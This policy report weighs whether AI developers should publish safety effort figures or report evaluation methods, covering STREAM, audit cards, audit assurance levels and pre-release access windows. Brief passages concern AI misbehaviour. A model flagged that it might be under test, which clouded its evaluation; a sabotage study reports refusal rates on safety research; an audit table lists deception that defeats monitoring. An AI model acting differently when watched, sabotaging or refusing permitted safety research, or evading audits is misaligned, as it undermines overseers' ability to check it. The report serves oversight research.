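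Companies were more forthcoming when the survey offered ranges. It asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, with options from under a week to over five weeks, and two companies chose "more than two weeks". These answers are comparable but coarse, because a company could truthfully choose "more than two weeks" and still give another evaluator only three days, as OpenAI gave Apollo with Astra.

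Headcounts would be most useful for the companies outsiders know least about. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not return the survey. With a published headcount, outsiders could check that judgement, which they cannot do now.

### Early warning

Effort figures might also reveal trouble sooner than test results. Suppose a developer halves its safety team in January and releases a model in March. The team probably did most of its work on that model before the cut, and its tests still run, so the system card may look normal. The effects might not appear until the next model, or until a fault that nobody looked for causes harm. A headcount published in February would show the cut. This argument assumes that cuts show up quickly in staff or compute figures but affect results slowly. If so, publishing the figures gives outsiders time to respond.

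Gan assumes a similar delay in a model where safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger, so earlier work protects more of what follows. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early on, lowers the chance to 51 per cent. Gan presents these numbers as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the real risk. If safety research works as Gan assumes, a cut to it could matter long before anyone sees the effects.

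Critics already treat shrinking safety teams as a warning sign. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised OpenAI to "Rebuild lost safety team capacity". When companies don't publish staff numbers, outsiders have to make rough estimates, as Olson did in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

A falling figure can also be a false alarm, as the lower GPU-hours for Astra may be. A safety team's share of research staff can fall while the team itself grows, if the company hires other researchers faster. The smaller share is a bad sign if safety work needs to grow with the company's research, but much less so if the company still releases the same number of models. To use the figures as a warning, readers would need both the total and the share over several years, with the definitions unchanged.

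### Competing on safety

The last argument is that publishing effort figures would let companies compete on safety effort. They already compete on speed and capability, which customers, investors and potential employees can compare using release dates and benchmark scores. Safety effort is mostly invisible, so a company that spends more on it gets little credit. If companies published effort figures, the bigger spenders could use them to attract customers and staff, and the others would have a reason to catch up.

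Bengio and colleagues want regulators to encourage a "race-to-the-top", in which the best companies' commitments help set the standard for everyone. They were writing about commitments to take specific safety measures when a model reaches a dangerous capability. The idea applies less directly to spending, because matching a rival's budget doesn't guarantee the same protection that copying its safety measures can provide.

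There is some evidence that public comparison affects what companies disclose. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. The evidence that public comparison affects what companies do is weaker. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's rankings, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the top-ranked companies were among those that weakened their pledges. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell in 2025, despite public ranking.

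### The relabelling objection

The main objection to all four arguments is that people who are judged by a number start trying to improve the number itself. A company that wanted a higher safety share could move its content moderators and reliability engineers into a department called safety, and the share would rise without anyone doing anything new. It could also raise its testing hours by paying for cheap, repetitive tests. A company that learned to do the same testing in half the time would look worse.

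A company can relabel compute as easily as it can relabel staff. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. The AI Futures Project concedes that a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because the company knows more than the regulator and partly because most research probably mixes the two.

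To address this, the proposal would require companies to publish the work as well as the number. Compute would count toward the minimum only if the company published the results and the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company could still pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would then mainly need to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

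The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to around 25 per cent once the scheme seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Auditors with full access to the records could let researchers withhold more in particular cases, but would make sure that any capabilities advance was disclosed. The group acknowledges that researchers may avoid experimenting on their company's most advanced systems for fear of leaking how they work, which could make their results less useful.

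This reply works well against the worry about disguised capabilities research, because publishing that research would reveal the company's secrets. It works less well for routine work that the company would do anyway and that competitors would gain little from seeing. For example, a developer could publish its ordinary reliability testing and count the compute toward its minimum. The reply also suits research better than red teaming, because publishing a successful attack can help attackers. OpenAI withheld the details of some attacks on ChatGPT agent for this reason.

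Simpler rules would prevent some of the other misleading counts. The Future of Life Institute's instruction to count each person once stops a company from listing the same engineer under three safety teams, but not from renaming a team so that it counts as safety. If companies also published the size and purpose of each team, readers could see when a safety total had risen because the company had started counting an existing department.

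Supporters can also accept that the figures will be imperfect. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blogger published a count of companies' publications while calling it accurate but dubiously connected to what it was meant to measure. That is reasonable for a blog post, which companies have little reason to manipulate. They would have a much stronger reason to manipulate a figure that regulators or customers relied on, so that figure would need stricter definitions.

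## The case for reporting methods and results instead

Stricter definitions would make effort figures easier to compare, but the figures still wouldn't show whether the work was done well. Developers could instead report what they tested, how they tested it and what they found. A reader who knows this may learn little more from a total of hours or staff, and a large total can make weak tests look convincing.

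Suppose two teams each spend 100 hours giving a model the same 100 questions about biological weapons. One team uses the finished product, which refuses 60 of the questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, for a score of 30 per cent. The other team uses a version without refusal training, which answers 75 correctly. The model is equally capable in both cases, since it correctly answers three quarters of the questions it attempts. But readers who saw only the lower score could underestimate what the model would do for someone who found a way past the refusals, and reporting the hours spent would not help them notice the problem.

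Teams also differ in their skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise its scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A team that didn't know these techniques could work just as long as one that did and still wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

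Outside evaluators can learn more in the same time if they have better access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time, access to the model and information about the model separately. Evaluators with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs, while those with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues still think time matters, because evaluators who have longer can design tests for the particular model and rerun any that went wrong. Reporting how many days evaluators had is therefore useful, but the number is hard to interpret without a description of their access.

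Describing methods also lets outsiders check the work. Someone who knows a test's questions, settings and scoring can repeat it and may find that the published score is wrong. A figure like the 9,000 hours for GPT-5 gives them nothing to repeat. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, official guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), takes a similar approach. Its minimum list covers the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and conflicts of interest, but not staff numbers, hours or spending.

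### STREAM

The most detailed proposal for reporting methods is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues published the first version in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) in chemistry and biology, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

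- **Threat relevance (3 criteria):** the danger that the test relates to, the scores that would suggest the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9):** the number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation (3):** the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and what testers did to get its best performance.
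- **Performance (3):** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline (5):** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what readers can use instead.
- **Interpretation (5):** the developer's conclusions, the evidence that would have changed them, predictions for the near future, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements.

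Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only to tests with human graders and another three only to tests that a model grades.

A reviewer grades each test separately on the first five groups and can grade the report as a whole on interpretation. On every criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also gives further details. For human graders, the minimum is to state their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. To get the full point, the developer must also say how many graders there were and how it recruited them. Information published elsewhere doesn't count. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

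McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all the criteria. However, the grades measure only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it completely. Readers would need expertise to notice the flaws.

### How the 2025 system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so the scores show what developers were reporting without it. For most tests, two analysts graded independently, then the whole team settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

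Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, apparently by treating alternatives such as human and automated grading as a single criterion. Sixteen were at least partly met by at least one document for some test, and eight of those were fully met. No document met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusions.

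The grades for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, shows how much a small detail of method can matter. It measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had its models choose a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had them select every correct answer, which is harder. On that version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's card could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, and knowing how many hours OpenAI spent on testing wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

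Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges of its criteria. They also chose companies that already reported more than most, which suggests that typical documents would score lower.

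Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of a 2026 system card against STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent, a larger but shallower check that used software to examine about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside organisations reported the same kind of result, the outside organisations filled in 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. The results include benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so they are only indirect evidence about safety testing.

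### Audit cards

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, pay more attention to the circumstances of an evaluation. They use "audit" for any systematic evaluation by an organisation, including a developer's tests of its own model. An audit card can be a separate document or part of a system card. Throughout it, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card has six fields:

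- **Who the auditors are:** their expertise, training and background.
- **What they evaluated:** the version of the model, the threats they considered, anything they left out, and what changes would make the findings obsolete.
- **How they evaluated it:** the design of the test, why it measures what it should, and how to read the scores.
- **Access and resources:** how deeply they could examine the model, how many auditors took part and for how long, and what computing power they had.
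- **Integrity:** how the auditors were chosen and paid, what their contracts prevented them from saying, and any conflicts of interest.
- **Review and communication:** who checked the work, who will see the results, and where readers can send corrections.

The checklist for access and resources also includes whether any shortage limited the testing. The answer could be more useful than the number of hours, because readers would learn which tests the auditors had to cut short or skip.

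Staufer and colleagues used the fields to grade 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside organisations. They scored each field 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only seven reports included any information on resources, and none of them scored more than 1. Three had information on integrity, most of it about the people in human comparison groups rather than the auditors.

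Researchers who write about evaluation have also paid little attention to resources. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 25 earlier works, and only four recommended reporting how much computing power the auditors had.

In an interview, someone who develops evaluations at an AI company said that reports leave out how evaluators were selected and trained partly because of time pressure and partly because people believe the technical details are enough to show quality. The second reason is the basic argument for reporting methods instead of effort. Staufer and colleagues disagree, because the time available can affect how thorough an evaluation is. They consider it crucial to report the time taken, at least until laws set timeframes for testing.

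### Where the two sides overlap

STREAM and audit cards both include effort figures, but neither proposes a company-wide total. In the table, "half credit" marks a figure that a developer must report to meet STREAM's minimum, and "full credit" marks one needed only for the full point.

| Kind of figure | STREAM | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human comparison group (half credit); graders (full credit) | Number of auditors |
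| Working time | Time allowed for people taking the test (half credit); rigour of attempts to get past safeguards, for example in time spent (full credit) | Auditors' time commitment |
| Calendar time | Time staff had to consider results before release (rough statement for half credit, number for full credit) | Time for the full evaluation |
| Compute | Limits on the model's running time or output (full credit) | Computing resources for the evaluation |
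| Money | Rough cost of a human comparison the developer didn't make (optional) | How auditors were paid |

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote fictional examples of good reporting, which include more figures on effort than the criteria require. In one, an internal red team spends six weeks and 240 person-hours developing ways around a model's safeguards, which is about one person working full time. In another, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, with 120 hours of help from red-team specialists and 40 from subject experts. A real system card with these passages would reveal more about staff time than the cards for ChatGPT agent and Grok 4.

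The disagreement is therefore about totals. A reader can better interpret the score on a refusal test after learning that two people spent 12 hours trying to get past the model's refusals, but not after learning that the company employs 200 safety researchers. Other proposals for reporting methods may also start to include some effort figures. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for evaluation reports, lists compute cost among the fields that future versions should consider.

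Method reporting is least able to replace effort figures in red teaming, where developers most often publish hours. STREAM's first version and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, both leave out red teaming. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, deals with automated tests. Audit cards cover red teaming, but ISED advises evaluators to withhold details of successful attacks from the public. The number of testers and hours may therefore be among the few things a developer can safely publish.

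### Work that nobody began

A report on methods and results describes the tests a developer ran. Under STREAM, a company that ran one biology test and described it perfectly would score higher than a company that ran ten and described nine of them perfectly. A company would lose no points for never testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks, or for never starting a research project on detecting deception. A small or shrinking safety team would at least give outsiders a reason to suspect such gaps.

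Supporters can reply that both proposals require developers to disclose some omissions. Under STREAM, a developer has to say if it didn't test the model under other conditions, and explain why if it made no human comparison or no attempt to get past the safeguards. An audit card records what the auditors left out. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which runs Evaluation Cards, treats each undisclosed detail as a claim that someone deliberately didn't make, and shows the gap alongside the result. If a regulator listed the risks that every developer should test for, a missing test would appear as a blank in the same way. Readers would then know which tests were missing. They couldn't learn this from a headcount, because a large team can neglect a risk that a smaller team covers.

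This reply works when someone has listed the missing work. It works less well for research on problems that nobody has yet turned into a test, or for dangers that come from how a company operates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that evaluating individual models is insufficient because risks also come from a company's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They want auditors to interview staff and see how the company allocates its compute. For such gaps, company-wide figures are better evidence than a test report. However, the auditors would examine confidential information and publish their conclusions, so the figures might never become public.

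## The case for withholding figures or showing them only to auditors

AI companies have said little in public about why they don't publish effort figures. When they defend secrecy, it is usually about other information, such as the details of successful attacks. Outside analysts have inferred most of the reasons for withholding effort figures, and people inside the companies have confirmed only a few.

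The most mundane reason is that reporting takes time, which an insider also mentioned to Staufer and colleagues. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an analysis from outside the companies, suggests that most unpublished safety research stays unpublished because writing it up takes time and the results are only small improvements. Compiling total hours would take some work, since staff would have to record the time they spent on each model, but counting staff or testers would take very little.

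### What rivals and recruiters could learn

Analysts have inferred the commercial reasons for withholding figures. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should see some non-public information only under protection, including records of how a company divides its compute. If a rival saw from such records that the share of compute used for training had jumped from 30 to 60 per cent in a month, it could guess that a large new model was coming and release its own sooner.

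Detailed staffing figures are sensitive. If a developer reported a new 40-person team working on one technique, rivals would learn that the company considers the technique promising. A yearly total for safety would reveal much less, especially if the developer published it after a six-month delay.

Competitors might also use staffing figures to recruit safety researchers, though no company appears to have publicly given this as a reason for secrecy. A headcount doesn't identify individual researchers, and their names are already on their papers. The worry is more plausible for very small teams. If a developer revealed that all its virology testing depended on three people, a rival could set the work back by months by hiring two of them.

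### Attackers and outside testers

Companies openly cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold information, as OpenAI did when it left details of some attacks out of the ChatGPT agent card. Charnock and colleagues add that full transcripts of internal tests could reveal facts about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. This is a strong reason to withhold some methods and results, but it rarely applies to effort figures. Knowing that FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours doesn't help anyone attack it. A breakdown of hours by type of risk could be an exception, because attackers might concentrate on whatever the company had tested least.

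Some developers also keep their testers' names private, but a company can do this and still report how long those testers had access. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations for evaluation but "we prefer not to disclose their identities". It gave no reason, and either the testers or the company may have wanted anonymity. In the same survey, Zhipu said that the longest access for an outside evaluator was more than three weeks, with safety filters switched off and no limit on queries.

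Testers also have secrets, such as test questions they want to reuse, which lose their value if a developer trains a model on them. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators could ask it not to retain their data, although this wasn't always technically possible before a release. Publishing the number of testers or days wouldn't expose the questions either.

OpenAI's other answers show that confidentiality also protects the developer. Evaluators can publish findings about a released model without asking, but their pre-release results are covered by non-disclosure agreements or need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards include. An evaluator might therefore need the company's permission to explain publicly how a short access window had weakened its findings.

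### Work spread across teams

A company could argue that a staff figure would mislead readers because many teams share the safety work. For example, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which followed Musk's court case against OpenAI, reports that OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety there. They were spread over teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to two safety teams OpenAI had dissolved.

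Suppose a company closes a 20-person safety team, and 15 of its members continue the same research in other departments. A count of the original team falls from 20 to zero, although the company has lost only five safety researchers. This is a good reason to explain figures for single teams, but a poor one for withholding a company-wide total, which would fall by only five if the company kept counting the other 15. Kolter's estimate suggests that OpenAI can produce such a total, but the company gave no team sizes in the institute's 2026 survey.

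### Legal exposure and the Federal Trade Commission

A precise number is easier to disprove than a vague claim. If a developer advertised 9,000 hours of testing and its records supported only 6,000, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might treat the claim as deceptive and act against the company. A claim of "extensive testing" would be much harder to disprove. Commentators infer that companies avoid exact figures partly for this reason.

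The legal risk has become more concrete since the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With both, investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what it did. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

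However, the companies' legal trouble did not begin with a wrong effort figure. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) connected the investigation with scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A company can evidently be sued over general claims about safety as well as over numbers. A figure with a stated definition and supporting records may be easier to defend in court than the word "safe". Legal risk is a reason to label estimates clearly, as OpenAI did when it called its GPU-hours for Astra a partial accounting.

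The subpoenas are also an example of compulsory but private disclosure. The FTC can obtain documents that the public can't, and these may show how many people worked on safeguards, although the topics Curi listed don't include staffing or spending. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas and declined to comment further. The FTC is collecting evidence for possible litigation, so the public may never see a conclusion unless the agency brings a case or settles.

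### Why companies disclose anything

Companies also have reasons to show how much safety work they do. Brundage and colleagues argue that many businesses and government agencies hesitate to adopt AI, and that credible evidence of safety can help a developer win their contracts. Such evidence also matters to insurers, some of which have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Fortune (2024) reported that a good reputation for safety was helping companies attract AI talent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough time for most outside evaluations, so a developer that gives its evaluators that long has a reason to report it.

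A company may also withhold figures to protect its reputation. Olson used a rough staffing estimate to suggest that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Correcting outsiders' estimates would benefit a company only if its team is larger than they assume. If companies decide on that basis, readers will mostly see flattering figures.

The clearest evidence of selective disclosure would be a company regularly publishing a figure and then dropping it when it got worse. Nobody appears to have documented such a case. OpenAI left an overall tester count out of the ChatGPT agent system card but gave one again for GPT-5 three weeks later, so the omission doesn't look like a lasting attempt to hide a decline.

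OpenAI's GPU-hours for Astra are evidence against selective reporting, because the company published them although they were well below the figure for GPT-5.6 and critics could easily present the drop as a cut. The evidence for selective reporting is better for figures that developers have never published regularly. Developers report outside testers, who make testing look independent, far more often than the size of their own safety teams. But this may also be because a testing campaign has a fixed list of participants, while developers have to decide who counts as part of a safety team.

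### Showing the figures to auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that companies show sensitive information to independent auditors. The auditors would give their full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. They would publish a summary of what they examined, what they concluded and how confident they were, with a statement that the summary was fair. The report would also list anything the auditors had left out and why. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

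The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the second level, auditors have grey-box access, which lets them see some of a model's internal data as well as its outputs. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several model versions, an organisation chart, a list of key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
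| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, compute records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, detailed compute accounts, internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
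| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given enough investment, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027.

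At AAL-1, auditors could count the safety staff on an organisation chart but would have to trust that the chart was accurate. At AAL-2, they could ask employees what they actually worked on. Compute is harder to check. AAL-2 auditors would see records of how the company allocated it, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take many claims about its use on trust.

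Charnock and colleagues address the narrower question of how much a developer should tell outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities. They set out three levels of disclosure for each of four kinds of information. They call data "dual-use" if it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics included | Proportion of dual-use data; estimates of how much got past filters | Detailed contents; how staff selected and filtered the data |
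| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings; settings for generating answers | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about what the tests found | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; known vulnerabilities | Design and measured performance of filters | Direct access to filters; safety training data |

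A brief statement can be as simple as a yes or no. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that OpenAI's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This gave METR some reassurance without showing it the results, but METR couldn't check the answer. Full transcripts would let evaluators check for themselves, though with a greater risk of leaks.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with methods common in other industries. Evaluators could use accounts that expire automatically, see only the information their task requires, or read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. These precautions take staff time, which the company could reduce by using standard contracts and appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

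The paper combines these levels of information with levels of access to the model. The lowest combination is black-box access with mostly minimal information, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days under every combination, twice as long as METR had for Opus 5.5. Charnock and colleagues consider the middle combination, with grey-box access, clearly within reach for frontier developers. But the information in their scheme doesn't include staff numbers, hours or spending, so an evaluator could receive all of it and still not know how many people had worked on the safeguards.

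Auditors who received these figures would need something to compare them with. If they confirmed that a developer had 60 safety researchers when it had promised to employ 80, they could report that it had broken its promise. Without such a promise, they would have to rely on their own judgement or an outside standard to call the team too small. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few detailed safety standards. Until that changes, readers could learn less from a public conclusion that staffing is "adequate" than from the number of researchers.

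### Trusting the auditor

Under confidential review, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Auditors of frontier AI could easily end up in the same position. In other industries, a client typically threatens an audit firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. If an auditor worked only for frontier developers and each paid the same amount, it would need at least seven clients to keep each one's share of its fees below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to keep each share below 10 per cent. There may not be enough frontier developers for even one such firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also take on other kinds of clients,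 or that AI may need a higher limit.

Their main reply is that a separate body should oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Lead auditors could not own shares in the companies they examined, and fees could not depend on the findings. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

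This would make careless or compromised audits less likely, but the public would still depend on an untested institution. Brundage and colleagues concede that financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest even after reform. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits, including METR and Apollo.

A developer can mislead even an honest reviewer. Fortune reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said chief executive Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are the easiest to carry out, but they are not designed to catch deliberate deception, so people who strongly distrust a developer would have little reason to be reassured by them.

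A company can have its figures audited and still publish them. Listed companies publish their accounts, and auditors check them against private records. An AI developer could likewise publish its total safety headcount and the definition it used, and let only the auditors see who was on each team and what they were working on. Rivals would learn little from the total, and outsiders could follow it from year to year and judge for themselves whether it was high enough.

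## Whether time and effort figures show how good the testing was

Outsiders can use a published total to judge whether a developer did enough testing only if more effort usually means better testing. The access window is the best figure for examining this, because evaluators often publish its length along with what they found and what they could not do in that time.

### Access windows from 2024 to 2026

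People measure access windows in calendar days, in working days, or as the time from first access to the model's launch, and these can give different numbers for the same evaluation. The time to launch is normally the longest, because the developer also needs time to read the findings. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. The time from first access to launch was four weeks, but OpenAI reported that METR's work took three weeks, and the period up to 1 August had 17 weekdays.

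The blogger miclchen compiled these dates and many others in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked them and advised readers to verify them at the source. Documents from developers and evaluators confirm the testing times for four of the models. OpenAI reports the three weeks for GPT-5, and METR reports two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports three working days of testing by the UK AI Security Institute and a one-week window for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

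Evaluators do not always publish how long their testing lasted, and METR (2026) does not give a length for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes an evaluator gets no time with a model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit the model to the UK institute before release, although it gave access to similar US organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

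In the table, a dash means that the source gives no figure. The launch dates behind the last column come from miclchen.

| Model | Evaluator | Length of testing or access | Source for length | First access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen | 9 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | miclchen | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | METR | About a week | miclchen | – |
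| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | OpenAI | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK institute | Under a week | miclchen | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK institute | 8 days | miclchen | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | miclchen | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic | – |
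| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | – | Anthropic | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | – | METR | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK institute | No access before release | ITPro | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | METR | – |

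Some of the differences come from how people count days. For o3 and o4-mini, miclchen quotes OpenAI as giving 15 days and METR as giving three weeks, and the two figures match if OpenAI meant working days. The UK institute's time with Claude models appears to have fallen from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6. But the eight days began on a Thursday, so if they were calendar days, they included only six working days.

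The testing windows show no steady trend in length. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks in 2025, then fell to two. The longest stated window is still shorter than the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. However, miclchen warns that many outside evaluations have no published duration, so these examples may not be typical.

### What evaluators could not do in the time

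Apollo Research's attempt to test Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator that needed more time. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. This made good behaviour hard to interpret, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo thought it would learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card says the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

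Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had treated Apollo's decision as a minor procedural detail when it should have been a warning. Anthropic gave the episode its own section in the card and called the results inconclusive. But the critique is right that the outcome mattered, because a reader who only counted the outside evaluators would still count Apollo.

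The UK institute reached conclusions about the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and compared it with two earlier Claude models. It found no sabotage, and it found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26 per cent of safety research tasks, compared with about 60 per cent for the earlier models. The institute warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

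The difference probably depended more on the question than on the number of days. An evaluator with suitable tests can run them quickly and compare the results with those for earlier models. If its tests are inadequate, it has to design new ones, and a few extra days may not be enough.

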